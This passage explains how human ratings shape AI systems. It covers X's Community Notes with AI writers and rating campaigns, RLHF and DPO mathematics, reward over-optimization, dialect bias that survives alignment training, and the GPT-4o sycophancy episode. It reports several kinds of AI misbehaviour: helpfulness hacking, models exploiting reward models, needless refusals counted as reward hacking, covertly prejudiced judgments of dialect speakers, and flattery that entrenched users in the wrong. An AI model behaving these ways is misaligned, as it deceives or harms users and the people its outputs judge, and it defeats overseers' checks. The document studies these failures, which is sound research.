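NewsGuard chose the posts, so its figure doesn't apply to false posts in general. It also doesn't show why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or raters split along party lines. Each problem would need a different remedy. DiResta's agent often can't find the facts because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

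Better writing might win over some raters from the opposing side. Mohammadi and Yasseri asked 893 Democrats and Republicans to write notes on political posts. An AI model then argued against each note, supported it or restated it. The writers revised their notes, and 1,354 other people rated both versions. Counterarguments improved notes the most among writers who used them, but writers were less willing to use counterarguments than support. The experiment measured how helpful people from both parties found the notes, but not whether the notes would have passed X's algorithm.

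In a related experiment, X lets a contributor's request for a note start an AI draft, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Other contributors then rate the draft and suggest improvements. Their objections could lead to revisions, whereas in the ordinary system they only lower the note's score.

### Organized rating

Requiring agreement makes it hard for one side to push a note through, but easier for one side to block it. In the example, 80% of raters on each side approved of Note B. If 30 more people on the right mark it unhelpful because somebody asked them to, the right's approval falls from 16 of 20 to 16 of 50, or 32%. The note's score drops from 0.50 to 0.26, well below the threshold, although 62% of all raters still approve of it.

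Something like this seems to have happened on X. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. Someone proposed a note refuting the claim the same day, and about three hours later it had a "helpful" rating. The account behind the post then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its channel on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note had gone back to undecided. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, since scores also change as ordinary ratings arrive. But the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another one had urged subscribers to rate notes in a particular way.

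Other campaigns may be harder to see than those organized through public calls on Telegram, which leave evidence that outsiders can find. The *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, lists a report on what Indicator calls a pro-Conservative influence operation inside the program.

According to *Contributor scores*, part of the Community Notes documentation, people must rate ten notes before their ratings can count, and X filters out contributors whose scores are too low. These rules stop a crowd of new accounts from voting a note down within minutes. They are less effective against people who usually rate sensibly but occasionally join a campaign. A publisher using bridging could watch for a sudden run of one-sided rejections on a note that both sides had already approved, and have an editor review the note before removing it.

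### Half the notes from the platform's own agent

X opened the program to outside agents, but a few accounts soon dominated it. Indicator calculated that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people running them as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta reported that the six dominant AI writers belonged to X. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and that in June it alone wrote 52% of the notes X showed, which received 55% of the views.

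Keith Coleman, who runs the program at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". X's team also argues that its agent has no special privileges. The agent uses the same interface, test and quota as outside agents, and its code is public. People still decide which notes appear. Li and colleagues, including Coleman, had argued before the launch that trust in the program depends on who judges the notes rather than who writes them.

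That is a good answer to the charge that X simply publishes its own opinions. But the company still writes the test, the quota formula and the scoring algorithm, and it supplies the model that writes the notes. Outside developers also have to pay for things X already owns. DiResta says her agent could read posts on X only if she paid for access to them or for Grok. Raters can only choose among the notes that somebody submits. If Grok overlooks a subject or misreads a type of source, the error will affect thousands of notes at once, and no single rating will reveal the pattern.

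Human writers are the main protection against such gaps. In June, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no AI note, while 42% had only AI notes. X interprets the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but it may also mean that nobody else had looked at the post. Li and colleagues worried that people would lose interest in writing notes once AI wrote most of them. R Street found that this hadn't happened by March, with human writers still producing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

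### Helpful and true

Raters on X judge whether a note is helpful but may not check whether it is true. Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI system learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. Requiring agreement between left and right, known as bridging, removes errors that appeal to only one side, but it doesn't prevent helpfulness hacking because people on both sides can believe the same plausible mistake.

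The best evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study by Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes, on a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. The three evaluations of AI notes measured approval and display, not accuracy, so they don't show whether the 97% figure still holds.

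The evidence that notes reduce sharing also predates the agents. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and others, in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In another, by Chuai and others, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete them. An AI note would probably have a similar effect whether or not it was accurate, so a false note on a true post would reduce that post's spread.

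To find out how often that happens, researchers could have specialists check a random sample of the AI notes that X has shown against the original sources. This would give the share of visible notes that are false. They would also need to check a sample of the notes that X didn't show, to see how many true notes the raters had held back.

So far, most known mistakes have been in notes that raters did not approve. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found one agent that seemed to lack the information that Donald Trump was president again, and raters kept its note off the site. Raters also never approved a note falsely claiming that a video of a protest crowd in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. But contributors can see notes awaiting a decision, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post that he later deleted. The agent eventually corrected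 itself, with a screenshot of its own note.

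## Training a model on ratings and testing what changed

X mostly uses ratings to choose among notes that people and AI agents have already written, but ratings can also change how a model writes. Developers usually start from preference comparisons and train the model to produce more of what the raters picked.

### From comparisons to a changed model

Suppose the news agent's model writes two summaries of each of 5,000 articles, and raters pick the better one of each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the score people would give a summary. The reward model is often a copy of the original model with an added layer that produces a number, called the reward, instead of text.

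The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects rewards to choices. The probability that a rater prefers summary A to summary B is

exp(*r*A) ÷ [exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)],

where *r*A and *r*B are the rewards and exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Only the gap between the rewards matters. With no gap, the probability is 50%, and with a gap of 1 it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

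In RLHF, the original model then writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. The algorithm tries to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over summaries that the new model writes, of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability), so it is zero if the model hasn't changed. The weight β sets the penalty per unit of distance. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards kinds of text that no rater has judged, where the reward model's scores may be meaningless.

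This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each summary a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to find a shortcut. If the rewards determine the best model's probabilities, then the probabilities also reveal the rewards. A summary's reward equals β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every summary of that article and cancels out when two of them compete. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts these ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model on the raters' choices. For a preferred summary W and a rejected summary L, it minimizes

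−ln σ(β × [ln(new W ÷ starting W) − ln(new L ÷ starting L)]),

where "new W" is the new model's probability of writing W, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*x*)]. The developer needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to generate new summaries during training. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round affect it most.

In early tests with small models, DPO worked at least as well as the older method, reinforcement learning. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. On news articles, a kind of text neither model had trained on, the rates fell to 36% and 26%.

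### How a modest majority becomes near certainty

In the earlier example of the article about housing benefits, the agent can write a confident but false summary saying that auditors found fraud, or a more cautious and accurate one saying that they found mistakes. At first, it writes each version half the time. Few raters open the article, and 70% prefer the false version.

To predict a 70% preference, the reward model needs a reward gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Because the agent starts from even odds, the odds of the false version after training are exp(0.85 ÷ β). At a penalty weight of 0.5, they are about 5.4 to 1, so the agent writes the false version 84% of the time. At 0.1, they are nearly 4,800 to 1. The table shows how the outcome depends on the raters:

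| Raters who prefer the false version | False summaries at weight 0.5 | False summaries at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Both weights are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 for most other tasks. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO both magnify majorities in this way, and report that developers typically choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At those weights, training can turn a modest majority into near certainty.

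Magnifying the majority view is useful when the majority is right. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that repeats it half the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement was probably random error, which magnifying the majority removes. But the formula also magnifies the majority view when most raters have missed a falsehood. Small improvements in rating can therefore matter a great deal. At a weight of 0.1, if a form gets more raters to open the article and cuts support for the false version from 55% to 45%, false summaries fall from 88% to 12%.

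The table describes the best solution to the training objective, but real training may stop before reaching it. A reward model also learns from many articles, so one mistaken vote about housing benefits would have little effect. The danger is a preference that raters show repeatedly, such as favoring confident wording.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it writes the false version 1% of the time, training raises this to about 5% at a weight of 0.5 but to 98% at 0.1. A heavy penalty creates the opposite problem, because the starting model can outweigh the raters' preferences. At a weight of 1, a model that uses one framing 99% of the time before training still uses it 98% of the time afterward, even if 70% of raters prefer the alternative. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme version of this "preference collapse" and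 reports it in two small models.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that a developer can preserve variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point. At one setting, the trained model would favor each answer in the same proportions as the raters. This makes sense when people reasonably differ, such as over whether a story about housing should lead with tenants or taxpayers. For the fraud claim, however, the model would still produce a false summary 70% of the time.

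### Evidence that training reduces harm

Training can substantially reduce harm that raters recognize. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, one of the first widely used models trained with human feedback, with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had no such training. The five adjectives that GPT-3 associated most strongly with African Americans were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy". For GPT-3.5, they were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic".

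Later studies found similar improvements. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 before and after Meta trained it to follow people's values. They asked the model whether it agreed with statements linking Black people to guilt, weapons or other negative things. The share of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. Training also reduced toxicity in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, however they combined the ratings.

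By 2026, some models favored Black people over White people in hiring tests. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models short biographies that differed only in the person's name and asked whether the person was hireable. On average, the models answered yes 3 percentage points more often for names associated with Black people than for names associated with White people. Studies of human employers have found the opposite bias. Törnberg thinks developers may have overcorrected because this kind of discrimination is easy to test for, but he had no earlier versions of the models to compare.

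### When the reward rises and quality falls

A reward model approximates human ratings imperfectly, and training can exploit its mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model being trained on those scores learned to exploit this and kept apologizing until the training run collapsed.

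A reward model can be accurate on past ratings and still mislead training. Suppose it scores 99 out of 100 summaries correctly but overrates any summary containing the words "according to official documents". A developer checking random summaries will find few mistakes. But training reinforces whatever scores highest, so the model being trained may start adding the phrase to every summary, even when no such documents exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model must be reliable on the outputs that training will push the model toward, as well as on those people have already rated.

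Over-optimization means training so hard against a reward model that real quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge the outputs at every stage would have taken too many ratings, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a second reward model on those labels. As they optimized answers for the second model's score, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

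For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold model's score with the formula

gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. A little calculus shows what happens if training goes too far. The gain is greatest when ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1 and returns to zero when ln *d* = *a*/*b*. Whatever the constants, a model that moves 2.7 times as far as the best point, measured by *d*, has therefore lost everything it gained. If it goes further still, it is worse than before training.

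Overoptimization also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted results from DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences were used as a proxy for real quality.

A rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every output one point too high. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks outputs perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no damage. Only errors that favor some outputs over others can mislead training. The paper also describes a case without retraining, in which a change to a system's instructions raised its score for giving the expected reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was imitating the wording of those reasons and was no more precise at finding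 defects.

Developers can easily miss over-optimization. During training they usually watch the reward and the distance from the starting model, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look normal while quality falls. Only a separate test can reveal this, and the paper says that many teams skip it or wait until the end. The news agent's publisher could have people check 200 new summaries at several points during training and keep the version with the fewest faults, even if a later version earns a higher reward.

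Another remedy is to collect new ratings of the changed model's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. If the model has started citing nonexistent documents in its summaries, raters can mark those summaries down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeating this process slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller gain.

### Separate harm ratings, written principles and expert corrections

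All these problems are worse if the training signal is a single preference that mixes accuracy with style. A developer can instead ask raters about quality and harm separately, which made raters agree more often in *Safe RLHF*, and train a reward model on each.

For the housing article, suppose 70% of ordinary raters still prefer the false summary, but 90% of reviewers who have read the article say it is more harmful. The false summary leads by 0.85 on quality and trails by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20, on harm. If the two scores count equally, it trails by 1.35 overall. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the model writes it 6% of the time instead of 84%. But if the developer gives harm less than 39% of the weight of quality, the false summary scores higher overall. A safer approach is to set a limit on harm and raise the weight on harm during training whenever the model exceeds that limit.

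Harm ratings are expensive because the reviewers have to read the articles. A cheaper method is to write down principles and have an AI model apply them. One principle for the news agent might be "Prefer the summary that accuses nobody of anything the article doesn't support." The AI rater reads the article and two summaries, picks one, and repeats this for thousands of pairs. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. People can read and debate written principles more easily than the unstated preferences of a thousand raters.

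AI raters can match people fairly well on everyday quality. When Rafailov and colleagues compared their best model's summaries with a rival's, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. On an easier comparison, the figures were 85% to 86% for GPT-4 and 87% for people. But the instructions also affected which summaries GPT-4 preferred. When the researchers asked only which summary was better, it favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and chose the best model's summaries 47% of the time. When they also asked it to consider conciseness, it chose them 54% of the time, closer to the 58% for people.

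An AI rater can also agree with people and be wrong, because both may prefer a false summary that is confidently worded. Törnberg warns that comparing an AI rater with people on a small sample is unlikely to reveal the rater's prejudices, and that switching to another company's model may not help, because models from nine organizations had similar prejudices.

Expert corrections provide the clearest signal. If an editor changes "Auditors have uncovered fraud" to "Auditors found mistakes but no fraud" and leaves the rest of the summary alone, the two versions differ only in that error. Ordinary comparisons are less clear. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the two answers in preference datasets often differ too little in the relevant quality for a model to learn from them.

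Training on such pairs is probably better than training on the corrected versions alone. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries, imitating only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the model, but learning from the pairs did. However, raters had chosen those summaries, not corrected them, and an expert's correction may be more worth imitating.

The drawback is that 1,000 corrections, at ten minutes each, would take an editor 167 hours. The publisher could have editors correct only serious faults, such as false accusations and wrong medical advice, and use those corrections to improve the written principles. An AI rater could then apply the principles to the other summaries, while people check a random sample of its choices.

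### Checking a correction

Before training starts, the publisher should set some articles aside for testing. It should split the articles by story, so that all reports on the housing audit, for example, are either in the training data or in the test. Otherwise, the agent could pass by remembering that the auditors found no fraud. Some test articles should cover subjects missing from the training data, to show whether the agent learned a general rule.

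The old and new versions of the agent then summarize the same articles. Raters whose judgments were not used in the training check the summaries in random order, without knowing which version wrote each one. The original raters might approve of features they had taught the agent to produce. The new raters should also answer direct questions about faults, with the article in front of them, because using the same kind of comparison for training and testing can exaggerate an improvement.

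If raters find no harmful summaries among 300, the agent may still be producing them. If 1% of its summaries were harmful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would be 100 harmful summaries a day for an agent that publishes 10,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries with no harmful ones. These figures assume that raters catch every fault. If they catch only 44%, as the experts who checked scores of teaching videos did, the rate that 300 summaries can't rule out rises to about 2.3%.

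The publisher should also run the matched test for bias on both versions of the agent. If harmful summaries fall from 10% to 6% overall, the rate may have fallen from 12% to 4% for one group and stayed at 8% for another.

Training can also create new faults. A model that loses points for harmful answers but loses little for unhelpful ones may learn to refuse too much. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats needless refusal as a form of reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high reward without doing the task. For the news agent, a refusal would be a message that it can't summarize the article. A test of 300 crime stories, all suitable for publication, might look like this:

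| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to summarize | 0 | 150 |
| Wrote a harmful summary | 24 | 12 |
| Wrote a sound summary | 276 | 138 |
| Harmful share of all 300 articles | 8% | 4% |
| Harmful share of the summaries written | 8% | 8% |

The number of harmful summaries has halved, but the summaries the agent still writes are no safer than before. The publisher would have to count refusals separately and have an editor judge which ones were unnecessary to see this.

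Models can also refuse some groups needlessly more often than others. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open models the same tasks from users who described themselves in different ways or wrote in different dialects. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. They hardly ever refused requests written in a dialect, but they answered those requests less cautiously on sensitive subjects. A test that counted only total refusals would have missed both differences.

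If the publisher uses a reward model, it should test that model too. A reward model's ranking of safe and unsafe responses can change when only the dialect changes. In one test by Mire and colleagues, a reward model scored two responses to the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" It scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave away the PIN. When the researchers translated the exchange into African American Language, it scored the answer higher. Training on those scores could teach a model to protect privacy in one dialect and not in another.

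*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers, and checking its calibration, meaning whether it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. Both checks would be useful for the news agent. For example, an editor could give it articles that quote false accusations in order to deny them, then check whether its summaries include the denials.

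### A correction that passed the obvious test

Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 described African Americans in flattering terms when the prompt named the group. In the rest of their study, the prompts never mentioned race. The researchers adapted the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear the same message in different dialects and judge each speaker. They gave 12 language models short texts, mostly tweets, in African American English or Standard American English. One prompt was "A person who says [text] tends to be", and they compared how likely each model was to continue it with various adjectives.

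One version of the test paired each of 2,019 tweets in the dialect with a translation into standard English. The meaning was the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the dialect. Another version used unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is less controlled but closer to how people write, and the results were similar. The researchers also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the stereotypes.

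An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives figures for the effect of human feedback. The researchers averaged people's ratings of each model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the model judged | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
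|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named as a group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect, with race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the first row is large and statistically significant. The change in the second is small and could be due to chance. GPT-3.5's top adjectives for speakers of the dialect were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". A developer who had asked only about African Americans by name would have thought the problem was solved.

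The prejudice also affected decisions. Given a description of a trial in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in the dialect and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for speakers of the dialect and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs.

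Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widened the gap between how models describe the group and how they judge its dialect. The feedback improved the descriptions, and there is no clear evidence that it made the judgments worse. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in ways other than human feedback, so comparing them can't show exactly what the feedback did.

Barnhart and colleagues dealt with that problem by training the models themselves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers, using DPO and two other methods. The training noticeably changed the model's associations with named racial groups but barely changed its associations with the dialect. Using a different starting model, longer training or other preference datasets made little difference. Translating the preference data into the dialect shifted the associations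 somewhat but didn't change the overall pattern. The bias was less one-sided than in Hofmann and colleagues' study, because Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very good and very bad traits.

Sun and colleagues found that value training can even increase an indirect bias. Besides asking Llama 3 whether it agreed with stereotypes, they had it match the words "black" and "white" with pairs of words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The model linked "black" with the negative word or the weapon 64.1% of the time before value training and 91.4% afterward. When the researchers replaced the colors with names typical of Black and White people, the trained model's rate was only 38.5%. Its internal activity suggested that it took "black" to mean a color and so didn't apply the caution it had learned about race. When the researchers made a smaller version of the model treat the words as being about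 race, that model's rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the trained model did take "black" to mean a color, some of the 91.4% may reflect associations with the color, such as mourning or gunmetal, rather than prejudice against people.

Newer models still rate the dialect harshly. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on matched texts in the two dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the dialect version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to call its writer hireable, by 31 points, although the same models had slightly favored applicants with Black names. Eighteen of the 19 rated the dialect texts as more toxic, by 9 points on average.

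The result for professional tone is the least surprising, since many people would also call informal writing unprofessional. The results for hireability and toxicity are more worrying, because the two versions of each text said the same thing. Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts, which he wrote by applying known features of the dialect, so real writing might produce larger or smaller gaps. He also didn't test versions of the models from before their training, so his study shows that the prejudice persists but not how human feedback affected it.

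In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects was generally larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap grew by 52% on average. This is a particular risk for AI raters, because the comparisons developers use for training put two texts side by side.

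Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from a small Llama model by training it to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. The training narrowed the gap for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for others. The improvements didn't carry over reliably to side-by-side comparisons. Even training aimed at a known bias may correct it only in the rating format the developer used.

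The news agent's publisher could run into the same problem. If it trains the agent to stop mentioning a defendant's ethnicity without good reason, the agent will pass a test that searches for ethnic labels. But it might still treat people differently because of their names, their neighborhoods or the way they speak. To test the effect of speech, the publisher could take articles that quote a witness and have native speakers of the dialect rewrite each quotation in it without changing the meaning. Raters would then check whether the agent more often calls the witness angry, doubts her account or leaves her out when she speaks the dialect.

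## When people prefer the harmful output

People can read a harmful output in full, understand it and reward it because they like it. In most of the failures described so far, the people giving feedback had instead missed something, for example because raters hadn't opened the article or the test hadn't included the dialect.

Suppose a reader of the housing story shouts at his neighbor, a recent immigrant, for cheating taxpayers. The site then corrects the story, and the reader asks the agent whether he was wrong to shout. The agent could tell him that he only stood up for honest people, or that he owes his neighbor an apology. Although he now knows the facts, he gives the first reply a thumbs-up, and the neighbor it harms never sees the conversation.

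### The GPT-4o update

The faulty ChatGPT update mentioned earlier was a new version of GPT-4o, then one of the service's main models. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI later reported that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new reward based on thumbs votes, new uses of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy down. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse.

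OpenAI's account gives no weights for these rewards, but a hypothetical example shows how changes that pass when tested individually can cause a failure when combined. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.2. The honest reply still leads by 0.1 after any two changes, but after all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and training starts to favor it.

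Before the release, the company's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and no one explicitly identified sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

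The numbers were therefore good, but a few people were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

Users then helped to expose the fault. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had seen enough to start undoing the update. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had "spoken up". Users' complaints may have succeeded where their votes failed because a vote covers a single reply, and because a complaint can name the problem. A user may welcome one compliment but can see that something is wrong after being praised for ten bad ideas in a row.

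### What agreeable replies do to people

The trial users' reaction to GPT-4o was not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

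The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, such as having announced a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had just had a miscarriage. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

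The table shows how much higher or lower people scored each item after an agreeable reply than after a disapproving one. All scales ran from 1 to 7 except trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
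| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), includes a table with slightly different figures, +0.63 for quality and −1.34 for repair. Both come from the first experiment with imagined conflicts, were measured on scales from 1 to 7, and are adjusted for which conflict people read about. They apply only to replies in the machine-like tone. For warm replies, the same table implies that agreement raised quality ratings by about 0.2 points and lowered willingness to repair the conflict by about 1.6. The effect on repair in the live chat was smaller, at −0.49, so quoting −1.34 as the effect of talking to a sycophantic chatbot would overstate it.

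Even the smaller effect on quality could matter in training. The published margin of error implies that quality ratings in the live chat varied by about 1.4 points from person to person. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant from the agreeable group would give a higher rating than one from the disapproving group about 59% of the time. Training can magnify such a majority, as the housing example showed. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that initially agreed and disapproved equally often would end up agreeing 97% of the time.

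The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after one conversation. The closest measure of behavior was a message participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault in the participants' real conflicts, and the disapproving model's replies blamed them regardless. Some of the people who became more willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took a neutral reply as approval.

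The second experiment casts doubt on AI labels as a remedy. People trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. If the reader is told that software wrote the reply about his neighbor, he may think less of it but be no more likely to apologize.

### Do ratings cause sycophancy?

Many researchers think models become sycophantic because people choose agreeable answers and training teaches the models to give more of them. Two 2026 papers challenge this explanation in different ways.

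*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. It used three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage, and ran three tests on every copy. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user objected, and the second how often it sided with a user's stated opinion. The third scored its advice for habits such as validating the user and avoiding direct guidance. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the score after the model had learned from example answers, and the second is after it had also learned from preferences.

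| Sycophancy score | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Giving sycophantic advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, but most of the sycophancy was already there. For advice, scores rose most when the models learned from example answers, from between 41% and 53% to between 75% and 84%. One large increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's score for siding with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final training stage. That stage rewarded answers that software could verify, so the increase is hard to attribute to raters who liked being flattered.

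This is good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Other AI models that had themselves learned from preferences wrote many of the example answers, so people's taste for agreement could have entered through the examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but can't trace it, because the companies behind the other models don't publish their training data. They also found that, judging by the models' internal activity, the preferred answers in all three models' data tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. They didn't test the change OpenAI had made, which was to add live users' votes to the training of a finished product.

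The other paper is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta. It used three public collections of human preferences to test whether people choose agreeable answers. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

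| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

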